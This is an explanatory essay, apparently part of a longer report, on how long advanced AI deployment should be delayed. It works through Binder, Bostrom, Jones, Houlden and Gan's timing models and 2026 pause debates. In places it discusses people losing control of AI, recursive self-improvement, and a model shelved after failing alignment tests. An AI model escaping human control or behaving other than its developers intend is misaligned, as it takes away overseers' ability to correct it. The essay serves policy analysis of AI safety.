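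The irreversibility effect also applies to moral knowledge. If people today are wrong about something as important as slavery once was, later generations may correct the mistake if they still can. This argument requires only that later people are likely to know better and will be free to act on what they know, even if no one today is confident about which beliefs are wrong.

Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, people in 1750 should have postponed the Industrial Revolution, which was also irreversible and unpredictable. This is a good objection to any rule that large changes should always wait. But we can ask the same questions about 1750 as about the valley. People then were unlikely to learn much about the effects of factories by waiting, since most of the information came from building them. Delay would have prolonged very high rates of child mortality. And steam engines did not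 threaten to kill everyone within a few years. The comparison fails wherever advanced AI differs on these points, and whether it does is mostly a matter of evidence.

MacAskill himself considers standing still dangerous. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who would tire and fall by staying in one place. If technology stagnated after people had learned to make dangerous weapons but before they could defend against them, they would face the same risk every century. Keeping options open may therefore require developing defences faster, and developing the systems that could remove those options more slowly.

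### Would later people use their options well?

An option is valuable because its holder can pick the better outcome. In the valley example, the expected value of 8 next period depends on the owner keeping the land if the plant is useful and developing it if not. Suppose instead that by then she has left the valley to an heir, who uses the news with probability *g* and otherwise develops the land regardless. Waiting is then worth 11 + 2*g*, which is better than developing now only if the heir is more likely than not to use the news. If the heir always chose the worse use, waiting would be worth only 5 + 3 = 8.

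The argument for preserving humanity's options similarly depends on our descendants learning what is valuable, caring about it, and being able to act on it together. Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that future lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not want to. Wealthy societies today can afford to treat farmed animals much better than they do, and the animals have no say in the decision. If the future contains large numbers of beings without power, such as conscious computer programs, the people choosing may not be the ones who bear the consequences.

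There are also reasons for hope. Later generations will know what earlier ones tried, and few people who understand suffering want it for its own sake. In a world rich enough to meet everyone's needs, treating others decently might require little sacrifice. These reasons don't establish that the future will be good on average. Anyone who thinks it will be should still value avoiding extinction highly, but somewhat less, to allow for the chance that survivors choose badly.

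If the future could be worse than extinction, survival helps only to the extent that people can recognise a bad course and leave it. A world where one regime controls all advanced AI might contain trillions of people yet have fewer real options than ours. A delay that left decisions with many accountable governments could be worthwhile even if it did not reduce the risk of extinction. But a delay that handed the decision to a regime nobody could remove would lose many of the options it was meant to protect.

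## How long do the models say advanced AI should be delayed?

Researchers have estimated that the best delay before deploying advanced AI is anywhere from zero to several centuries. They disagree partly about how quickly AI is becoming safer, but more about which losses from waiting to count.

### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder published the simplest model in 2021. It concerns the launch of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The launch either kills everyone or succeeds and ends all other threats to humanity. Until the launch, humanity faces a constant hazard rate *h* from other causes. Waiting prolongs that exposure but gives researchers time to make the launch safer.

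Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that a launch at time *t* would succeed. The chance of surviving until then is e^(−*ht*), so the chance that all goes well is

*W*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × *P*(*t*), and therefore *W*′/*W* = *P*′/*P* − *h*.

People should wait while the chance of success grows by a proportion greater than *h* each year, and launch when that proportion equals *h*.

Now suppose the risk of a failed launch, *r*, falls at a steady rate *s*. The chance of success is 1 − *r*, and it rises by *sr* a year. Setting *sr*/(1 − *r*) equal to *h* gives the risk at which to launch:

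*r* = *h*/(*h* + *s*).

The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach this level.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, the best launch date depends on *h*. When *h* is a 0.1% yearly chance that something else destroys civilisation, people should launch once the risk reaches 1%, after about 39 years. But an individual can also die of old age or disease. The average person has about 40 years left, which corresponds to a hazard rate of 2.5% a year. With *h* at 2.5%, people should launch once the risk reaches 20%, after about 9 years.

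| Plan | Chance that an average person alive today lives to see a successful launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 50% | 50% |
| Wait 9 years | 64% | 79% |
| Wait 39 years | 37% | 95% |

The 39-year wait is the best plan for humanity and the worst of the three for the average person, who would probably die before the launch. The facts about AI are the same in both columns.

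Binder concludes from the formula that a new safety technique could increase the danger to humanity. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own hazard rate at 1% a year and accept a launch risk of 9%. The technique could make a launch attractive to that government while it was still too risky for everyone else. This doesn't quite follow from the model, because the government would launch at 9% anyway once ordinary research had reduced the risk to that level. The worry is justified if other countries could have used the extra time to prevent the launch.

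### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out the best launch date for people alive today, leaving aside the future generations considered in his earlier *Astronomical Waste*. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom thinks launching a superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

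He begins by comparing an immediate launch with none at all. He assumes that a superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *r*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

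Bostrom has since explained that he does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise. Another reason not to act on the figure is that, like the ordinary NPV test, it compares launching now only with never launching. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching now gives people 700 years of life on average, compared with 40 if AI is never launched. But Bostrom's formula puts the best launch 9.4 years from now, and waiting until then gives about 910 years. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is therefore about 210 years of life per person. People gain by waiting because research makes the launch safer. Nobody in this version learns anything, so none of the gain is quasi-option value.

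Bostrom then changes how much the extra years count. The table applies his formulas to the same case, and each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount future years at 3% | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
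| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year adds less to a long life than to a short one | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 33 years today and the present 40 years are worth 18, so the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who had to launch now or never would therefore refuse a 50% risk, but if they could choose when to launch, they would do best to wait 11 years. In the last row, people are averse to risking the life they have. Bostrom takes the strength of this aversion from studies of how people value length of life.

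The best delay varies much less than the limit does, because it depends mainly on the death rate and how fast the risk is falling. Even if life after a launch were infinitely good, people should not launch immediately unless the risk were already below 34%. This threshold comes from Binder's formula, with the 3% discount rate added to the 2.5% death rate.

The results are less stable if safety improves slowly. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delays for the four rows are zero, 29 years, zero and 4.4 years.

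### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, and perhaps use its help, then slow down as they use up the easier improvements. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

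Suppose the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety improves by 5% a year both before the system exists and in the five-year phase. The risk will be about 39% when the system is ready, and the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 20%. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's tables end at either 3.6 months or 1.3 years, because research slows at those points. Binder's formula, with *h* at 5.5%, shows why a slowdown can end the pause. While the risk is falling by 25% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 16%, but once the pace drops to 5% a year, any risk below about 52% is low enough to launch.

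Bostrom also considers the case where people can speed up development, and summarizes the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If the system is ten years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This launches the system ten years earlier than letting development run its course and then pausing for the same time, but the risk is 26% instead of 16%. The earlier launch makes sense only if deaths in the meantime count heavily. If other dangers to humanity as a whole amount to 0.1% a year, launching ten years earlier avoids about one percentage point of that risk but adds ten points of launch risk.

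The case for hurrying depends on the assumed burst of rapid progress. The case for a short pause also depends on the death rate before launch. If ageing research brought that rate down to its post-launch level before the launch, the best pause in one scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If nearly finished systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause for a planner who began that scenario with a 20% risk would shorten from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

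### When tests can change the plan

In the last version of Bostrom's model, researchers learn about the system's risk by testing it. When the system is ready, they consider risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, an average of 50%. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. It drops to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. The best plan is therefore to launch early after good results and do more safety work after bad ones.

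We can calculate the quasi-option value of a single test by assigning invented values to the outcomes. Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, a failed one is worth nothing, and going back to do more safety work is worth 50. Launching now without a test has an expected value of 60. With a test, the developer launches after a pass, which has an expected value of 76, and goes back to safety work after a fail. The chance of a pass is 60%, so the expected value with a test is 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 50, or about 66, and the quasi-option value is about 6. It would be zero if the developer intended to launch whatever the result. Bostrom stresses that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond.

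In his full model, testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one scenario, tests raise the average delay from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety research stays productive for longer, tests cut the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk at launch. People are better off in both scenarios because they wait longer for systems that look dangerous and less for those that look safe.

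The gain in expected utility is at most 3.6% across the eight scenarios. All of it is quasi-option value, since the best plan without tests already includes a pause in every scenario. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. The tests are certainly weak, since in the first scenario a system that starts with a 99% chance of killing everyone is launched after 8.9 years on average, when its risk is still roughly 38%.

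### Growth against extinction

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life, whereas the economist Charles Jones measures them mainly in consumption and finds that people should often accept much less risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) summarises and extends Jones's model.

In its simplest form, society runs an AI for *T* years and then switches it off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate *g* and there is a yearly extinction risk of δ. Society therefore chooses *T* to maximise e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* is consumption after *T* years of growth. Running the AI slightly longer adds *gcu*′(*c*) to utility and puts δ*u*(*c*) at risk, so society should stop when

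*u*(*c*)/(*cu*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer, because their lives get better and extra goods add less to them. If the AI produces growth of 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

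| γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2%, *g*/δ would be 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

The value of γ matters most if AI could make consumption unlimited. With γ at 1, utility has no upper limit, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. With γ at 2, utility can rise only from 6 to 7, so the highest acceptable risk is one in seven. Nobody has experienced consumption near 55 times today's level, so evidence about how people value money now is a weak guide to which γ applies.

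Unlike extra consumption, longer lives offset deaths directly. In one of Jones's examples, AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and people discount their own future at 1% a year. They should then accept a risk of up to about 25%, however little they care about extra consumption. Bostrom gets his high limits by assuming much longer lives.

Houlden drops the assumption that growth stops when the AI is turned off. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, the optimal length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15 when γ is just above 1. When γ is 2, society should not run it at all.

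Houlden also considers a pause that makes the AI safer. If a six-month pause lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, the effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.3%. In Houlden's original calculations, the best length for a pause was zero in most cases and 5 or 13 years in others. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had stopped at local optima instead of finding the best pause overall. In the corrected version, pausing is best in more cases. This is plausible where γ is high, because people who gain little from extra consumption also lose little by waiting for it.

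In these models the danger lasts as long as the AI runs, so a longer run is always riskier. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with Philip Trammell, reached a different conclusion about growth. As Bostrom summarises the 2020 version, people may now be in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy them but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the chance of long-term survival, even if it raised the risk for a while.

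Speed helps in this way only if risk comes with time rather than with progress. Suppose a dangerous stage of technology lasts 50 years, with a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 22%, and going through the stage twice as fast cuts it to 12%. If the stage instead consists of ten inventions, each with a 2.5% chance of causing catastrophe when first used, the total is again 22%, but going faster doesn't reduce it. Hurrying increases the risk if it leaves less time to make each invention safe. In Binder's model, the hazard of waiting is the first kind of risk and the risk from the launch is the second. People who expect most of the danger to come from the launch therefore have little reason to hurry for safety's sake.

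### What if people care about more than their own lives?

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected that almost nobody is indifferent to human extinction. One of them recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people who care only about themselves is 8 months. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. (The same reader found a mistake in Bostrom's table of delays, where one entry of 14.3 years should be about 31.)

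Life expectancy changes slowly around Bostrom's best date, so even a modest concern for later generations would justify a longer delay that greatly reduces risk. This is the most damaging criticism of using his figures in practice, because it accepts nearly all of his assumptions.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and so worth examining separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. That seems right, so government spending cannot settle the question. Surveys don't settle it either. Another reader cited one by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked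 in the simplest way, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and to live in a world they understand themselves. Bostrom had considered concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. But this covers only relatives who are already alive. He also suggested that AI might help people understand the world better than they do now.

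In the models, extinction is also the worst possible outcome, but another reader pointed out that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. We can add this to Binder's model by assuming that a failed launch would be as bad as a successful one would be good, with extinction counted as zero. The acceptable risk then halves, so the average person should launch at a risk of 10% instead of 20%, and reaching that lower risk takes another 7 years.

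### Who should consent to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building a superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life.

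The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, and here the patients disagree. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, then by Binder's formula someone with ten years left should launch now, while someone with sixty years left should wait about 12 years, until the risk is 14%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the healthy and comfortable do. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring the best date forward. But giving them priority doesn't give anyone the right to accept the risk on behalf of people who would refuse it.

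When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that working out the consequences of different dates can inform the decision, no matter who should make it. He added that the real decision will probably not come from a fully legitimate process. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. Häggström worries more that policymakers will take the results literally. Bostrom writes in his paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could fail.

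### How fast is AI becoming safer?

All of these delays depend on the pace of safety research, which nobody knows how to measure. The table applies Binder's formula to a launch risk that starts at 50%.

| Yearly rate at which the risk falls | Best plan for an average person (*h* = 2.5%) | Best plan for humanity (*h* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now, at 50% | Wait 170 years, until 9% |
| 10% | Wait 9 years, until 20% | Wait 39 years, until 1% |
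| 50% | Wait 5 years, until 5% | Wait 11 years, until 0.2% |

If safety research is slow, launching immediately is best for the average person, who would die before waiting made AI safe. For humanity as a whole, slow research is a reason to wait much longer. News that safety research was going badly would therefore widen the gap between the two recommended delays. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

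People could also learn the pace of research by waiting. Suppose an average person thinks the launch risk is equally likely to fall at 1% or 10% a year. If she must fix a date now, her best choice is to wait about six years, which gives her a 54% chance of living to see a successful launch. If a year's work would reveal the true pace, she could launch after that year if progress was slow and wait the full nine years if it was fast, which would raise her chance to 56%. The increase is another quasi-option value, which Bostrom's model leaves out because its planner knows the pace of research in advance. Houlden likewise suggests that pausing may preserve option value when people don't know how dangerous AI is, but warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research. Without that investment, a year's delay would also reveal little about how fast the research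 could go.

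## How is the option to wait being kept open in AI development?

The models that calculate the best delay assume a planner who decides when to launch advanced AI, but nobody has that power. A company can stop its own work and a government can stop the companies on its territory, though a rival elsewhere may continue. The option to wait has value only for those who can wait, so its value depends largely on who could stop and for how long.

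### Asking for an option

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but it did not ask anyone to pause yet. The request was similar to paying for stronger foundations under a flood wall so that engineers can raise it later if they need to. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), makes the request sound like a demand to stop at once.

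Anthropic warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. A useful pause would need several leading developers in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop together and prove to one another that they had. According to The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause as self-improving systems edge closer* (2026), the company thinks this is harder than nuclear arms control, because developers can hide a training run more easily than a missile silo and the equipment has many innocent uses. A developer that secretly continued could also take the lead. Governments learned to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic says such arrangements took decades to build, and "We don't have that long." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the barriers are even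 greater than Anthropic suggests.

Some critics doubted that the company meant it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, pointed out that the request came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A commercial motive would not change how hard a pause is to verify, but the suspicion matters because no pause can work unless Chinese developers believe that American ones have stopped.

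### Paying for it in advance

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear-weapons analyst Panda (2026) advises experts to do the technical work on verification now, even if a political agreement looks unlikely. This is sound advice for anyone who wants to keep options open, because if inspection methods take five years to develop and governments are willing to negotiate for only one, the work has to come first. Panda also stresses the tedious but critical task of defining terms. For example, a treaty that limits "training" has to specify whether improving an existing model counts.

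Some of the checking looks feasible. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can detect, and inspectors can also distinguish training from serving customers. It is harder to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, because both use the same chips and often the same methods. To enforce a rule that halts only the second kind, inspectors would need to understand what the researchers are doing.

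In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls this access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to providing it without waiting for other companies and has begun working with such evaluators. They can report on what happens inside Anthropic, but they can't tell the company what a Chinese developer is doing.

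The Washington think tank IFP lists 23 preparatory measures for governments and companies, including whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and a larger budget for the US government's AI testing centre. It chose measures that would not systematically disadvantage cautious companies or create a regulator likely to be misused.

The US government can already act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security, and President Trump set up a 30-day government review of the most powerful American systems before public release. Both measures restrict who can use a finished model, but they don't stop a company from training the next one.

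### What companies have delayed

Several developers once promised to stop under certain conditions. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces an August 2026 letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders reminded them of this. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In 2025 OpenAI and Meta made narrower promises to halt development if a model reached a critical level of danger without adequate safeguards.

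Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, published by The Next Web in November, reported that the organisers of a statement against the company cited this decision. Dropping the commitments kept open Anthropic's option to continue, but removed one of the few reasons a rival had to expect Anthropic to stop.

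Companies have since delayed work without having committed to do so. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This fits the theory's description of waiting, since the company ran a test, got bad news and changed its plan. But it waited only until November to release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally to develop the next one.

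Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, the pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

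Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) reaches a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the model it starts in January will probably be better than the one it would have started in November.

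Both figures may be right, because Anthropic's staff get six more weeks to prepare for this training run, while a legislature that needs time to pass a law gets two or three days.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research. Amodei (2026) suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days. Lifland's median estimates assume that developers follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

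| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period delays progress more than once because developers use each model to help build the next. These estimates all come from a forecasting model with wide margins of error, but the ranking seems plausible because a rule that slows every round of research should matter more than a single late start.

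In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it included a verifiable global freeze that covered China. If so, much of his disagreement with people who want a pause is about whether anyone can verify one.

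### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

A government could also slow AI development through regulation. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors, at a level such as 1% a month. It also estimates that if the leading country's developers halted, their closest foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. A regulator might therefore want to promise that the monthly risk will stay under a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when the regulator can keep both promises.

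The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−*S*).

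The ceiling is a hazard rate of 0.049 a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times as high. To get under the ceiling, *S* must therefore reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. If the companies put all their computing power into safety, *S* would grow by 0.236 a month, so this would take

4.05/0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

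They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times Gan's fitted value, they cannot keep both promises under any plan.

Passing that test is not enough, because the companies also have to spend some computing power on developing the AI. Gan's solution is for them to put all of it into safety research for a year, without advancing capabilities, and then follow the original 18-month path. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value.

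| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can she keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, after 12 months of learning | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, after 7.5 months of learning | 8% | 4.1% |

Better evidence about safety research is valuable here even if it doesn't change the research itself, because a regulator who can rule out values below the fitted one can offer a shorter pause and charge customers less than a third as much for it.

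The 13% figure understates the drawbacks of the longer plan. Customers would get no service for 30 months, and the loss looks small over five years only because the services that follow are worth so much more. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months throughout, but it is hard to see who would pay for that if the companies had nothing to sell for those 30 months.

On its own, a ceiling of 0.049 a month on the hazard rate would allow a total risk of up to 77% over 30 months, slightly more than the risk at full speed. The plan gets the risk down to 8% because it keeps the hazard rate far below the ceiling for most of that time.

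All the important inputs are judgments, as Gan says, and most come from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The fitted value comes from the group's guess that a strict safety regime, which Gan represents as a one-year pause, would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Other forecasters put the danger much lower. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, the formula's minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. The model is useful for showing what a regulator would need to know, but nobody could use 0.57 as a threshold for judging real research.

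### How a pause can fail

Bostrom argues for a short pause just before launch but warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good. The dangers he lists in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include that a pause may come too early, that developers may evade it, that it may end in a sudden jump in capability, and that it may never end.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early. In his September essay, he compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The same reasoning now supports slowing down, because he considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

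Delaying a pause in order to study better models may gain little. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause devoted largely to safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if it starts immediately, and no later start does better. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what people learn early on goes out of date, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate one. In the basic scenario, a pause of the same kind does harm if it starts after about 16.7 months, because the companies are already running a dangerous model while they wait. Gan counts these months from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering, so the results don't apply to 2023. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Rather than try to pick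 the best month, he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious about a deal.

The objection that worries Anthropic most is evasion, which has force against any company that stops unconditionally. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause that the company can end. A leading developer would stop capability research, define the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, move the researchers to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. Lifland's plan for the United States would also let American developers resume if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, but only as fast as they had to.

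A company that can end its pause needs much less confidence that its rivals will also stop. Suppose it would gain 20 if they did. If they didn't, it would lose 3 by pausing briefly and then resuming, or 30 by staying stopped. A pause that the company can end is worthwhile if the chance that rivals follow is above 13%, whereas a permanent one needs a chance above 60%. Stopping may also be the company's only way to find out what its rivals would do, so it is a small, reversible step that allows learning by doing.

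Irving admits that it is not easier in every respect to win support for such a pause, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had responded, and companies do not usually act on such evidence. In the racing models, too, restraint depends on how quickly each side can see the other stop, which is why Clark (2026) concludes in *Import AI 468* that any slowdown will require companies to share information.

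A pause could be followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because chips keep accumulating during it and developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends. The AI Futures Project favours pausing but warns that computing power left idle under an international agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ended. In Gan's model, however, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it, because companies then move through the later stages faster and spend less time operating each dangerous model.

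That result assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how fast it comes. Suppose a stretch of progress takes four months and carries a 2% risk each month, or about 8% in total. A company that goes twice as fast finishes in two months. Its total risk is still about 8% if the monthly risk doubles to 4%, but about 16% if hurried work makes the monthly risk four times as high. Developers could avoid this added risk by resuming at the old pace and putting the extra chips into safety, as in Gan's replay, but somebody would have to enforce that after the pause had formally ended, when every developer could go faster.

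A pause may also become permanent without anyone intending it. Under Gan's ceiling with no deadline, development finishes 12 months late if safety research is as productive as the fitted value, 25 months late if it is half as productive, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieved nothing, the ceiling would never permit the final model. Never building the model is the right outcome if it is that dangerous, but not if the assessors have overestimated the danger.

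Most people who want to slow AI down say they do not want to stop it forever. Dean Ball, who signed an open letter calling for preparations to pace AI development, told Mowshowitz's readers in effect to expect a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom. A pause may still last longer than its supporters intend, because the inspectors and chip controls that make it hard to evade also make it easy to prolong. A treaty could be designed to lapse unless its members voted to renew it. This would protect the option to resume, but a government that expected the treaty to lapse would have a reason to stockpile chips.
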